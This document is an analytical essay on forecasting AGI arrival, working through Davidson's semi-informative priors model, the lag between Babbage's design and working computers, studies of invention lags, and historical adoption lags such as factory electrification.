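The second input, the number of virtual successes, is the least intuitive. It determines how much failed years lower the estimated chance of success. With a first-trial probability of 1/N, v virtual successes and n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n/v). Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. The yearly chance falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson thought 1/600 was an overreaction, since 50 failures in a row are not very surprising when each year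 has a one per cent chance of success. He thought the fall to 1/105 was too small for someone who began with little idea of how hard AGI would be.

### From failed years to a probability

With one virtual success, we can get a formula for any start date and any number of years ahead.

1. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n), so the chance of failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n).
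2. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the year after it is (N + n)/(N + n + 1).
3. When we multiply these two fractions, N + n cancels. The same happens at every later step, so after m years only the first numerator and the last denominator remain. The chance of m more failures is (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1).
4. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

chance of AGI within m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

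This formula reproduces three of Davidson's figures for the probability of AGI by 2036. Counting from 1956, n is 64 and m is 16. Laplace's rule has N = 2, which gives 16/81, or 20 per cent. N = 100 gives 16/179, or 8.9 per cent, and Davidson's preferred N = 300 gives 16/379, or 4.2 per cent.

Under this formula, before any failures have been observed, the chance of success within N − 1 years is exactly one half. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore means that AGI has an even chance of taking more than 299 years from the start date.

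### Counting from Babbage

Davidson gives no figures for a start date of 1837, but they can be calculated from his formula. From 1837 to the end of 2020 there were 183 failed years. With N = 100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(100 + 183 + 16 − 1), which is 16/298, or 5.4 per cent instead of 8.9 per cent. With N = 300, it is 16/498, or 3.2 per cent instead of 4.2 per cent.

The next table repeats the calculation for the end of 2026, assuming that AGI has not arrived by then.

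| Start date | First-trial probability | By 2036, from end of 2020 | By 2036, from end of 2026 | By 2042, from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| 1837 | 1/100 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| 1956 | 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1837 | 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The forecasts for 2036 fall by more than a third between 2020 and 2026, but only because ten years remain instead of sixteen. The last column again covers sixteen years, and its figures are almost the same as the original ones, because six more failures add little to the 64 or 183 already counted.

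Starting with Babbage in 1837 instead of in 1956 cuts the forecast by 40 per cent when N is 100 and by 24 per cent when N is 300, but the choice of N changes it more. Starting in 1837 with N = 100 gives 5.4 per cent, which is higher than the 4.2 per cent Davidson gets from 1956 with N = 300. The formula adds N and n together, so an earlier start date has the same effect as a lower first-trial probability. Counting from 1837 with N = 100 gives the same forecast as counting from 1956 with N = 219.

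The start date has a much bigger effect on the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving. With N = 100, that date is 2183 if we count from 1956 and 2302 if we count from 1837. This 119-year gap equals the gap between the start dates, whatever N is. People who quote only this kind of date can therefore appear to disagree far more than people who compare their chances for the next decade or two.

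Babbage's date matters more under two other choices. One is to use half a virtual success. With N = 100, moving the start from 1956 to 1837 then cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 6.4 to 3.3 per cent. The other is to allow for AGI being impossible. Davidson tried giving this an initial chance of 20 per cent, which rises with every failure. With N = 100 and one virtual success, it reaches 29 per cent by 2020 with a 1956 start and 42 per cent with an 1837 start. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 6.3 per cent with the 1956 start and 3.1 per cent with the 1837 start.

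### Five more start dates

The table below gives the chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, assuming one virtual success. The figures in the bottom four rows are Davidson's, except those in the 1837 column. All the others come from the formula.

| First-trial probability | 2000 | 1956 | 1945 | 1837 | 1650 | 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 43% | 20% | 17% | 8.0% | 4.1% | 0.23% |
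| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 11% | 6.5% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

The start date matters a lot in the top row but hardly at all in the bottom row, except in the last column. Davidson explains why with the example of a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If the traveller had expected rain on half of all days, the estimate for the next day falls from 1/2 to 1/12. If the traveller had expected rain on only one day in 50, ten dry days are no surprise, and the estimate falls only from 1/50 to 1/60. Similarly, someone who always thought AGI would take about a thousand years learns little from either 64 or 183 years of failure.

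There is also a limit to how much a late start can raise the forecast. If we ignore every failure before 2021, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/115, or 14 per cent, with N = 100, and 5 per cent with N = 300. A forecaster who wants a higher figure from this version of the model needs a higher first-trial probability.

In the 1837 column, Laplace's rule, which is very optimistic about the first trial, still gives an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 after 183 years of failure. Anyone who counts from Babbage and arrives at 1 or 2 per cent must therefore have thought AGI extremely difficult before counting any failures. Davidson similarly concludes that the lack of AGI since 1956 is a good reason to doubt that it is very close, but not a good reason to give it almost no chance.

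### Which date fits best?

Davidson counts a year as a trial only if it included sustained research aimed at building AGI. That makes 1956 a natural start date, because the Dartmouth workshop that year set up a field whose founders wanted machines to match every feature of human intelligence. A forecaster could instead start in 1945, when the first digital computers appeared, but this adds only 11 years and changes the forecast very little.

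Davidson chose 2000 because that was roughly when $1 billion could first buy machines capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a colleague's median estimate of what matching the brain would take. Researchers before then may have had little chance of success, however good their ideas were. The history of neural networks supports this, since the supercomputers of the 1970s were far too slow to train AlexNet. But the person in isolation would not have known that hardware was the obstacle, because that is clear only in hindsight. Researchers in those decades also failed at things that needed better ideas, so I would give those years some weight.

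The earlier start dates require a much looser definition of trying to build AGI. Around 1650, philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. The case for 5000 BC is that people have tried to automate parts of their work since societies began, and AGI would automate all of it. Both descriptions are true, but neither group was trying to build anything like AGI.

Babbage's date falls between these cases. AI needs a programmable machine and he designed the first one, but he wanted it for mathematics. Few people took up the idea for decades after he died. Nearly all of the 119 years between 1837 and 1956 contain no trial by Davidson's definition, so 5.4 per cent is too low for a forecaster who otherwise accepts N = 100.

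### Giving early years less weight

Instead of counting a year fully or leaving it out, a forecaster can count part of it. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the model, explains why this is necessary for very early start dates. Without it, the model treats a year in ancient times as offering the same chance of AGI as a year today. (The guide also gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4 per cent, which is actually his forecast for 2036.)

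Davidson tried three ways of weighting the years, and scaled each so that the average year from 1956 to 2020 counted as one trial. The first used world population, assuming that twice as many people make twice as much progress. The second used the world economy's percentage growth each year. The third used growth in French income per person, because France has usually been near the technological frontier and has long records. He thought the third was the most relevant but the hardest to measure, and that it probably understated ancient progress, which often increased population rather than income per person.

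| Weighting | Trials from 5000 BC to 1956 | By 2036, N = 100 | By 2036, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts fully | About 7,000 | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| World economic growth | 220 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| World population | 168 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| French income per person | 139 | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Nothing before 1956 counts | 0 | 8.9% | 4.2% |

All three methods reduce seven thousand years to at most about two hundred trials, which brings the forecasts much closer to those that start in 1956.

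They also show that the plain count from Babbage is severe. It adds 119 full trials before 1956, almost as many as the French figures give for all of history since 5000 BC. Weighting those years by population reduces them to about 40 trials, because the average world population between 1837 and 1956 was roughly a third of the average since. With N = 100, the forecast for 2036 is 7.3 per cent. Even that is probably too low, because population is a poor measure of research into thinking machines, which involved almost nobody before the 1940s. If each year from 1837 to 1956 counts as a tenth of a trial, the forecast is 8.4 per cent.

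### Counting researchers instead of years

AI research has grown so quickly that a year in the 2010s contained far more work than one in the 1960s. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1 per cent increase in total researcher-years so far, where one researcher-year is a year of work by one person. He used percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much research AGI will take. Under this definition, going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years is as promising as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

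A field growing at a steady rate has the same number of these trials every year, and a faster-growing field has more. The American research workforce grew by an average of 4.3 per cent a year between 1930 and 2014, which Davidson treated as normal. For AI he used 11 per cent, based on the growth in published papers. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field.

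We can put this into the same formula by counting in ordinary years. The 64 years since 1956 become about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8 per cent, almost double the 4.2 per cent from calendar years. The faster growth adds past failures as well as future trials, but with N at 300 the added future trials have the larger effect.

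Babbage's date makes little sense here, because there were no AI researchers before about 1940. Starting from zero research also creates a technical problem, because the first researcher-year would be an infinite percentage increase. Davidson avoids this by assuming that a small amount of relevant research had already happened by 1956.

A later start date makes more difference here than it did with calendar years, because it removes more failures. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises Davidson's central estimate from 8 to 10 per cent and his high estimate from 15 to 25 per cent. With calendar years, the same change raised the high estimate only from 9 to 12 per cent.

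### Counting doublings of computing power

Davidson's other definition is based on the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. He counted each 1 per cent increase in that amount as one trial, but we can count doublings instead without changing the results if we adjust the first-trial probability to match.

Davidson started with the computation that $1 would buy in 1956. By 2020 computation was about 100 billion times cheaper, and training GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million, so the computation used in the largest training run had doubled about 59 times in 64 years. He expected computation to become another 100 times cheaper by 2036. The computation used in the largest run would then double 11 more times if the run cost $100 million, or 21 more times if it cost $100 billion.

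To choose a first-trial probability, Davidson needed to compare computation with research. In the study of AlexNet's efficiency, better methods had halved the computation needed about 5.5 times in seven years, while the total amount of AI research had roughly doubled. He concluded that one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of computation.

At the normal growth rate of 4.3 per cent, research takes about 16.5 years to double, so each doubling of computation counts as about 3.3 ordinary years. The 59 past doublings then count as 194 years, and the future ones count as 37 years in the cheaper case and 69 in the more expensive one. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7 per cent in the cheaper case and about 12 per cent in the more expensive one.

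Davidson's overall estimate from computation was higher, at 15 per cent, because he also included estimates based on the computation done by brains and by evolution. In two of these, the count of failed attempts starts only when a training run reaches 10²¹ operations, about what a human brain does in two weeks by his colleague's estimate. Training AlexNet took a two-thousandth as many operations, so under those two estimates every attempt before the late 2010s was too small to count as a failure.

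Davidson combined the three definitions. He gave each an initial weight of 30 per cent, gave the remaining 10 per cent to AGI being impossible, and then adjusted the weights for how well each had predicted the lack of AGI so far. This gave an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. More cautious choices lowered the 2036 figure to 1 per cent, and more aggressive ones raised it to 18 per cent. He set the weights by intuition, so the range is more informative than the central figure.

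### Is research really a series of trials?

The model assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, but AGI could never have arrived in the first year of research, and each year researchers build on earlier work. Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic and suggests a few ways round it. The simplest is to start counting later, perhaps in 1966, once researchers had had time to make some progress.

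He also built a version in which researchers must complete several independent parts to reach AGI. This makes early success very unlikely, as it should be. He chose the inputs so that the chance of AGI within the first 100 years matched the original model's. With N = 300 in the original model, the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two parts and 6.9 per cent with a hundred. A version in which researchers must complete the parts in order behaves similarly, and after about fifty years its yearly chance of AGI is within a factor of two of the original's.

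These versions agree so well partly because they don't specify how much work is left, which allows for the possibility that only one part is missing. If we knew that three independent parts were still missing after 64 years, Laplace's rule would give each a 20 per cent chance of being completed by 2036, and the chance of completing all three would be 0.8 per cent (0.2³). So for anyone who can say what AGI still lacks, the objection is stronger than Davidson's comparison suggests.

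A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, made the more basic complaint that there is no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability that could affect all the later ones, and called the approach "useless". Davidson's report contains an answer to the first part. A forecaster can drop the idea of trials and treat the model as a guess about the total effort AGI requires, with an even chance that it takes less than N − 1 years. The forecaster then doesn't need to identify a first trial, but still has to choose N. Davidson calls his arguments for 1/300 "fairly weak", and the choice of N affects the forecast more than any other choice.

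Another worry is that the same method would give absurd events, such as someone finding the philosopher's stone, a respectable chance. Davidson replies that the inputs would be different. The start date would be much earlier, because people tried to turn lead into gold for centuries. Few people work on it now, and there is a much stronger case that it is impossible, whereas human brains show that general intelligence is possible. The reply works for alchemy, but it also shows how much the result depends on judgements made before anyone uses the formula.

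The model deliberately excludes all evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. This is its biggest omission, and Davidson admits some people will consider that evidence the most important. He meant his figures as a starting point for people to adjust. In 2021 he thought they were too high for the next few years, because AI was then so far from AGI. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central forecast for 2036 would fall from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent. A forecaster who took account of the AI systems of late 2026 would probably adjust that figure upwards.

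## How long do inventions usually take to appear?

Davidson's model requires an estimate of how long an ambitious project should take. One possible source is the time between Babbage's paper and a working computer. The first working programmable computer, Zuse's Z3, ran in 1941, 104 years after the paper. Whether that was unusually slow depends on what we measure.

The wait from idea to machine starts when someone describes a design that could work, while the invention lag starts when people could first have built the invention, whether or not anyone had thought of it. In 1926, for example, the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a device similar to the transistor, the tiny switch in modern chips, 22 years before Bell Labs filed its own. But Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, points out in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* that the materials of 1926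 were almost certainly not good enough to make one that worked. The invention lag was therefore much shorter than the 22-year wait.

The Analytical Engine took a long time to go from idea to machine, but its invention lag is disputed. The lag was about a century if gears or relays were good enough, but at most 38 years if a practical computer needed vacuum tubes.

### Ahead of their time or behind it

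The economist Alex Tabarrok sorted ideas into three kinds in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2010):

- Some ideas come ahead of their time, before anyone can carry them out. His examples are Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter and the Analytical Engine.
- Others are of their time. Several people often have them at once, as happened with calculus, the telephone and the theory of evolution.
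- A few are behind their time, because people could have had them much earlier. Tabarrok's main example is experimental economics, which tests ideas about economic behaviour in controlled experiments. Another is the randomised clinical trial, which compares patients who receive a treatment by chance with patients who don't. He thinks Aristotle could have proposed it.

He suggests that late ideas face an extra obstacle because people ask why, if an idea is so good, nobody has done it before. That question is hard to answer when the idea needs no new technology.

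On The Roots of Progress, Crawford also groups Babbage's computer with the helicopter, as an idea that came long before the technology it needed. But the two cases are not much alike, because Leonardo had no engine that could have lifted a helicopter, while Babbage had a workshop that made accurate parts. If a Victorian firm could have built a slow but useful Analytical Engine, the computer belongs with the clinical trial, as an invention that appeared later than it could have.

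### Potter's 190 inventions

We can't judge how common long delays are from a few famous examples, so in 2026 Potter examined a list of about 190 inventions. He had compiled it for his earlier article from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He kept only inventions from 1800 to 1970 because earlier records have more gaps and historians have had less time to study later inventions.

Potter asked the AI model Claude for the earliest date each invention could plausibly have appeared. A date qualified if a workshop of the time could have produced the invention within five years. The invention lag is the difference between that earliest date and the date it actually appeared. Potter got usable dates for 166 inventions.

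| Invention lag | Share of inventions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 years | 64% | 106 |
| 50 to 100 years | 18% | 30 |
| More than 100 years | 18% | 30 |

Nearly all the inventions that took more than a century appeared before 1900. Tabarrok returned to the subject on Marginal Revolution in May 2026 and found the results reassuring because they show that people usually invent useful things soon after they become possible. The aeroplane is a typical case. It needed an engine that was powerful for its weight, and such engines appeared around 1880. Powered flight became feasible in the late 1880s at the earliest, and the Wright brothers flew about fifteen years later, in 1903.

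The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came very late by this measure, and canning and the Jacquard loom came quite late. Babbage got his punched cards from the loom, so he might have had them from the start if weavers had mechanised sooner.

Tabarrok asks whether the late inventions have anything in common but does not suggest an answer. One possibility is that several needed no recent component. The first stethoscope was a rolled-up tube of paper, and early canning needed little more than sealed jars and boiling water. Inventions like these can be centuries late, but one that needs a ten-year-old part can be at most ten years late, however slow its inventors are. This would help explain why long lags became rare after 1900, when more inventions relied on recent science and on each other. If so, the shorter lags would not prove that inventors got faster.

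### How far to trust the dates

Every lag in the study depends on an estimate of when the invention could first have been made. Claude had to judge what a workshop in, say, 1750 could have made, and no experiment can test that judgment. Potter published his full prompt and Claude's answer for every invention, so readers can at least check the reasoning.

Hindsight distorts this test more than factual mistakes do. A workshop told to make a stethoscope has already been given the hard part, the idea of listening to a chest through a tube, and could easily do the rest in five years. The test therefore tends to set the earliest possible date too early and overstate the lag before the invention appeared.

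Researchers can also easily overlook something an invention needed. Crawford was surprised that navies did not use flags to send detailed messages until the late 1700s, since flags are ancient and the need was obvious. Then the historian Anton Howes pointed out that sailors needed telescopes on board to read the flags at a distance, which made the earliest feasible date much later. Some of the 30 lags of more than a century may turn out to be shorter for the same reason.

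Other features of the study make lags look too short. The list contains only things invented by 1970, so nothing that became possible in 1930 can have a lag of more than 40 years. If an invention became possible in 1930 but nobody made it until 1990, its 60-year lag is missing. Inventions that have been possible for centuries but that nobody has yet thought of are missing too.

These errors bias the results in opposite directions, and we cannot tell which is larger. The finding that most lags are under 50 years seems reliable enough as a description of famous inventions, but the exact percentages are much less so.

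### Where the computer fits

Potter's list includes digital computers. In his earlier article, he sorted the inventions by the kind of problem their inventors had to solve and put computers under electronics, along with vacuum tubes and television. Electronic inventions had the shortest lags in the 2026 study.

This classification largely settles the argument about Babbage in advance, because a digital computer made of vacuum tubes could not have come before the vacuum tube, so its lag has to be fairly short. But the Z3 and the Harvard Mark I worked without vacuum tubes. Potter put some inventions, such as engines that raised both mechanical and chemical problems, in two categories. He could have listed the programmable computer as mechanical or electrical too, and then its earliest plausible date might have been a century earlier.

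| If a computer needed | Invention lag | Place in Potter's results |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum tubes | 38 years | With the 64% that took up to 50 years |
| Only gears or relays | About 100 years | On the edge of the slowest 18% |

Even on the longer count, the computer was slow to appear but not an outlier. About one in six famous inventions took at least as long.

Potter's earlier article has some evidence on which row is right. He counted how many of the 190 inventions had more than one independent inventor. In 105 cases, someone else had at least described a design that might have worked or seriously tried to build one, and in 72 of those, someone else succeeded or came close. For example, seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel. When several people succeed at nearly the same time, it is usually because something they all needed had recently become available or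 they all faced the same new problem.

The computer fits this pattern very well. After a hundred years with no finished machine, Zuse, Aiken and the ENIAC team completed three between 1941 and 1945. Only ENIAC used vacuum tubes, so demand again seems to explain the timing, although cheap, reliable relays from the telephone industry must have helped too.

A long wait for an invention is stronger evidence that it was hard to make if many people were trying to make it. More than thirty people in England and Scotland tried to build a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, so their 45 years of failure are good evidence that reapers were hard to make. The century-long wait for a general-purpose computer is much weaker evidence of difficulty, because only Babbage, Ludgate, Torres Quevedo and a few others worked on anything like one.

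### When should a delay surprise us?

Crawford began by asking why people waited so long for the bicycle, and later decided that most such delays need no special explanation. *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, published by The Roots of Progress, sets out his reasons. He starts counting the delay only once an invention is technically possible and somebody is willing to pay what it costs. Technical possibility can depend on scientific knowledge, components, materials and ways of making parts. He also does not count impractical prototypes.

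After that, someone still has to get the idea, find the time and money, and try things that fail. Crawford expects this to go faster when there are more researchers, communication is quick, and the market is large. Taboos slow it down. In the 1600s, for example, people frowned on machines that saved labour.

Crawford would not be surprised by a wait of many years for a recent invention, several decades for one in the eighteenth or nineteenth century, or centuries for one before that. More than fifty years separated Thomas Newcomen's steam engine from James Watt's much better one, and more than ten separated Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin from its use as a drug. Both gaps seem normal to Crawford, as does a long wait for something with a small market, such as wheels on suitcases.

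The computer gets a different verdict depending on which test it was failing:

1. If it needed vacuum tubes, the clock starts in 1907. A wait of 38 years is fairly long for the twentieth century, but early tubes were poor and ENIAC needed thousands of them to work together.
2. If gears were good enough and someone would have paid, the clock starts around 1840. A wait of a century is too long even by Crawford's standard for the period.
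3. If gears were good enough but hardly anyone would have paid, the clock starts when the customers appeared in the 1930s and 1940s. The wait is then only a few years.

Crawford writes that he cannot immediately think of a delay his model fails to explain. One reader objected that a model is not really falsifiable if it can attribute any delay to social conditions. The three verdicts on the computer support this objection, because someone who finds the second awkward can switch to the third.

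The model is still useful as a list of things to check. Someone could test it properly by writing down the requirements for an invention before it appeared and then timing the wait. Nobody has a list of requirements for AGI that most experts accept, so we cannot yet say whether the wait for AGI has started, or when.

### Eleven ambitious projects

Davidson wanted to know how long research takes when a whole field is pursuing a difficult goal. AGI research is more like this than like a lone inventor's work on a new kind of loom. His report for Open Philanthropy mentions eleven examples with a median of 75 years, and he describes them in a supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. The intervals below use the dates he gives there and count the entry on DNA as two.

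| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1930: nobody knows of the strong nuclear force | 1945: the atom bomb | 15 |
| 1927: nobody knows that DNA carries genes | 1957: biologists understand how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 30 |
| 1900: folk remedies for most infections | 1962: most of today's classes of antibiotics on the market | 62 |
| 1900: no controlled powered flight | 1969: people on the Moon | 69 |
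| 1945: the first general-purpose digital computer | 2015: more than 3 billion internet users | 70 |
| 1895: nobody knows of the electron | 1970: the standard model of particle physics | 75 |
| 1880: electrification of Britain and the US begins | 1960: electrification complete | 80 |
| 1789: Lavoisier's definition of an element | 1871: Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| 1927: nobody knows that DNA carries genes | 2020: biologists can edit DNA in living cells | 93 |
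| 1881: the first solar panel | 2017: 2.6% of the world's electricity is solar | 136 |
| 1712: the first commercial steam engine | 1860: steam supplies 80% of power in the US | 148 |

The median is 75 years and the mean is 78. Both match Davidson's figures, which he took to suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

The table's entries for the computer, electrification, solar power and steam start with a working machine and measure how long it took to spread, rather than how long it took to appear. Without those four, the median falls to 69 years and the mean to 61. The remaining starting points are also imprecise. In 1895 nobody was trying to write the standard model, and physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938, seven years before the bomb.

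Davidson starts the computer's development in 1945, when it already worked, and so leaves out the century after Babbage. Replacing that entry with the 108 years from Babbage's paper to ENIAC would raise the median only slightly, from 75 to 80 years. But it would move the computer from one of the quicker examples to one of the slowest, with only steam and solar power taking longer.

### What a list of successes leaves out

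Davidson says he chose all eleven projects because they succeeded. This selection bias matters because someone in 1956 could not have known whether AI would turn out like antibiotics or like the projects left off such lists. For example, when Davidson was writing, physicists had been working on fusion power for about seventy years, and it still supplied no electricity to any grid.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose twenty fields each pursue an ambitious goal. Eight succeed, four of them within 75 years, and twelve never do. Someone who lists only the successes will find a median of about 75 years and conclude that a new project has an even chance of succeeding in that time. The true chance was four in twenty, or 20 per cent. In Davidson's formula, an even chance within 75 years corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/76, while a 20 per cent chance corresponds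 to 1/301.

His own conservative estimate is 1/300, and he reduced it by a factor of three to allow for this bias. By the arithmetic above, that estimate would be about right if three in five such projects fail. Nobody has counted the failures, so the size of the correction is a guess.

Davidson gives two reasons for not lowering his estimate further. First, his model counts a year only if a serious field was still working on the problem, and people usually abandon hopeless research. Second, most experts think AGI is possible. The first reason is weaker, because fields can keep going for a long time on hope and funding, as alchemy did. There are also reasons for a lower estimate. AGI may be more ambitious than anything in the table, and it may turn out to be thousands of specialised systems that each need their own work. A field with a fixed goal may also succeed less often than one that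 explores and takes whatever it finds.

### Conjectures and other comparisons

Lists of open problems in mathematics help avoid selection bias because they include problems nobody has solved. AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures (statements that mathematicians believe but have not proved) stay open, without choosing them for their difficulty. An unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year of research.

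If that chance stayed the same every year, half of all conjectures would be settled within about 118 years, which is close to the 111 years from Babbage's paper to the Manchester Baby. Davidson's model gives a longer wait because it lowers the yearly chance after every failure. Starting from 1/170, it reaches an even chance of success after 169 years.

Davidson considers the data on mathematical conjectures the best he has, but also the least relevant. A single proof settles a precisely stated conjecture, whereas a new technology has many parts and people can disagree about whether it works. The figure also describes mathematicians working without modern AI, so it doesn't show how fast people solve such problems now.

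He used two more comparisons, mainly to keep his estimate from going too high. He estimated that researchers in 2020 were trying to build about ten technologies that could transform society, and he put the expected number to arrive in the next ten years at less than 0.5. He also looked at how rarely any technology has transformed work and society.

| Comparison | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
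|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Technologies that have transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The optimistic 1/50 conflicts with the two upper limits, and Davidson's preferred range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 excludes it. Epoch AI notes that his conclusions depend heavily on the choice of comparisons, though the estimates other than 1/50 are not wildly different. Even the most favourable value in his range, 1/100, gives AGI only an even chance of arriving within about a century of 1956, so a wait as long as Babbage's would not be unusual.

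### First versions are usually poor

It can be hard to say when an invention appeared, because the first version of a new device is almost always terrible, as AI Impacts found when it looked at major advances such as flight, the telegraph, the laser and penicillin. The first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic nonstop barely made it. Newcomen's engine was so inefficient that it was worth using for little except pumping water out of mines, and steam engines were not good enough to move vehicles until about 1800.

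The first version of an invention is usually not very useful, because the quickest way to make something work at all is to ignore everything else a user would want. Theodore Maiman was the first to build a laser, in 1960, partly because his rivals had chosen designs that promised to be more useful but were much harder to get right. The main exception AI Impacts found was the atom bomb, which was a usable weapon from the start. Its material was so scarce and the war so urgent that its designers could not build a series of weak trial versions.

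AI Impacts did not check these patterns systematically, and most of its examples came from a study of sudden jumps in technology. Inventions that improved gradually, such as guns and mobile phones, may not follow them. The early computers do fit the patterns, though. The Baby took 52 minutes to solve its first problem, and the Z3 could not vary its next step based on a result.

Babbage tried to skip this stage by planning a large, fast machine from the start. The Scheutzes settled for a cruder difference engine and finished it. A small, slow Analytical Engine with a store of twenty numbers would have been little use, but it might have shown a sponsor that the idea worked.

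This pattern suggests that the first AGI could be slow, unreliable and expensive. Davidson's definition would exclude it if it cost more than a person doing the same work. Two forecasters could therefore agree about what laboratories will build and when, yet give dates for AGI several years apart because one counts only a version that people can afford.

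## How long do inventions take to change the economy?

Once an invention works, people have to buy it, learn to use it and change other things to suit it. The adoption lag is the time between a working invention and its widespread use or measurable economic effect. The four entries in Davidson's list that measure spread (computers, electrification, solar power and steam) range from 70 to 148 years. People who expect AI to change the economy slowly rely mostly on precedents like these, rather than on the wait between Babbage and the first computers.

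### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks thinks people make bad predictions about technology because they confuse four processes that run at very different speeds. His blog's archive page dates the post to 1 August 2026, almost four years after the release of ChatGPT.

| Process | Length | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, about 60 years |
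| Hype | Not stated | AI agents, absent from San Francisco's bus adverts in mid-2025 and all over them a year later |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, begun in 1991 and adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of deployment at scale | Container shipping |

The figure of sixty years for neural networks makes sense if we count from 1960, when the version of the artificial neuron that became standard appeared, to the chatbots of the early 2020s. The wait was almost eighty years if we count from the 1943 model, which Brooks also mentions.

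Brooks says that once an idea works well in the laboratory, major refinements can arrive every six months or so. His own experience of self-driving cars suggests that businesses change more slowly. In 1987 he saw a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich. He first rode in one in 2012, and in 2026 he took a driverless taxi that dropped him at the wrong place.

If we count from ChatGPT's release, Brooks's figures imply large-scale use of AI in 2042 or later and a reshaped economy after 2072. The fifty-year figure is a rule of thumb, though. He lists technologies that he says took that long but gives no start and end dates. A reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter and that AI might need only ten years. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had also made about all his other examples. His warning is fair, but it doesn't address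 the reader's claim that the cycles are getting shorter, which dates could confirm or refute.

### Why factories waited for the electric motor

Economic historians have measured one adoption lag in detail. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and belts connected them to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains the drawbacks of this system: the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use; a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory; and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

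Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883. Many began by replacing only the steam engine. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Later they used several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. The biggest gains came when every machine had its own motor.

Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could have one storey and lighter walls. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the building faster. They could also alter one department without shutting down the rest.

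*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright 1999) give the share of American factory machinery that ran on electric motors. The last column comes from Devine.

| Year | Share driven by electric motors | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 322 |

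Output per hour rose by 28 per cent from 1899 to 1919 and by 72 per cent from 1919 to 1929. This faster growth began about 36 years after the first factory motor, when motors already drove half of the machinery.

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to the old steam-powered factories, which were worth keeping while they still worked. Adding electric motors to them brought only some of the benefits of electrification. Firms built fully electric plants in large numbers when investment picked up in the 1920s.

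Besides redesign, cheaper electricity and higher wages contributed. Electricity did not become cheap for most factories until after 1914, when big power stations replaced small generators. Wages rose as mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wage was 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. This gave firms a strong reason to use workers more efficiently. The lag might have been much shorter if power had been cheaper or labour more expensive in 1900, so forecasters cannot assume that other technologies will also take 36 years.

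David told this story to explain a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David answered that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electric dynamos. Fortune (2026) reports that commentators now apply Solow's line to AI.

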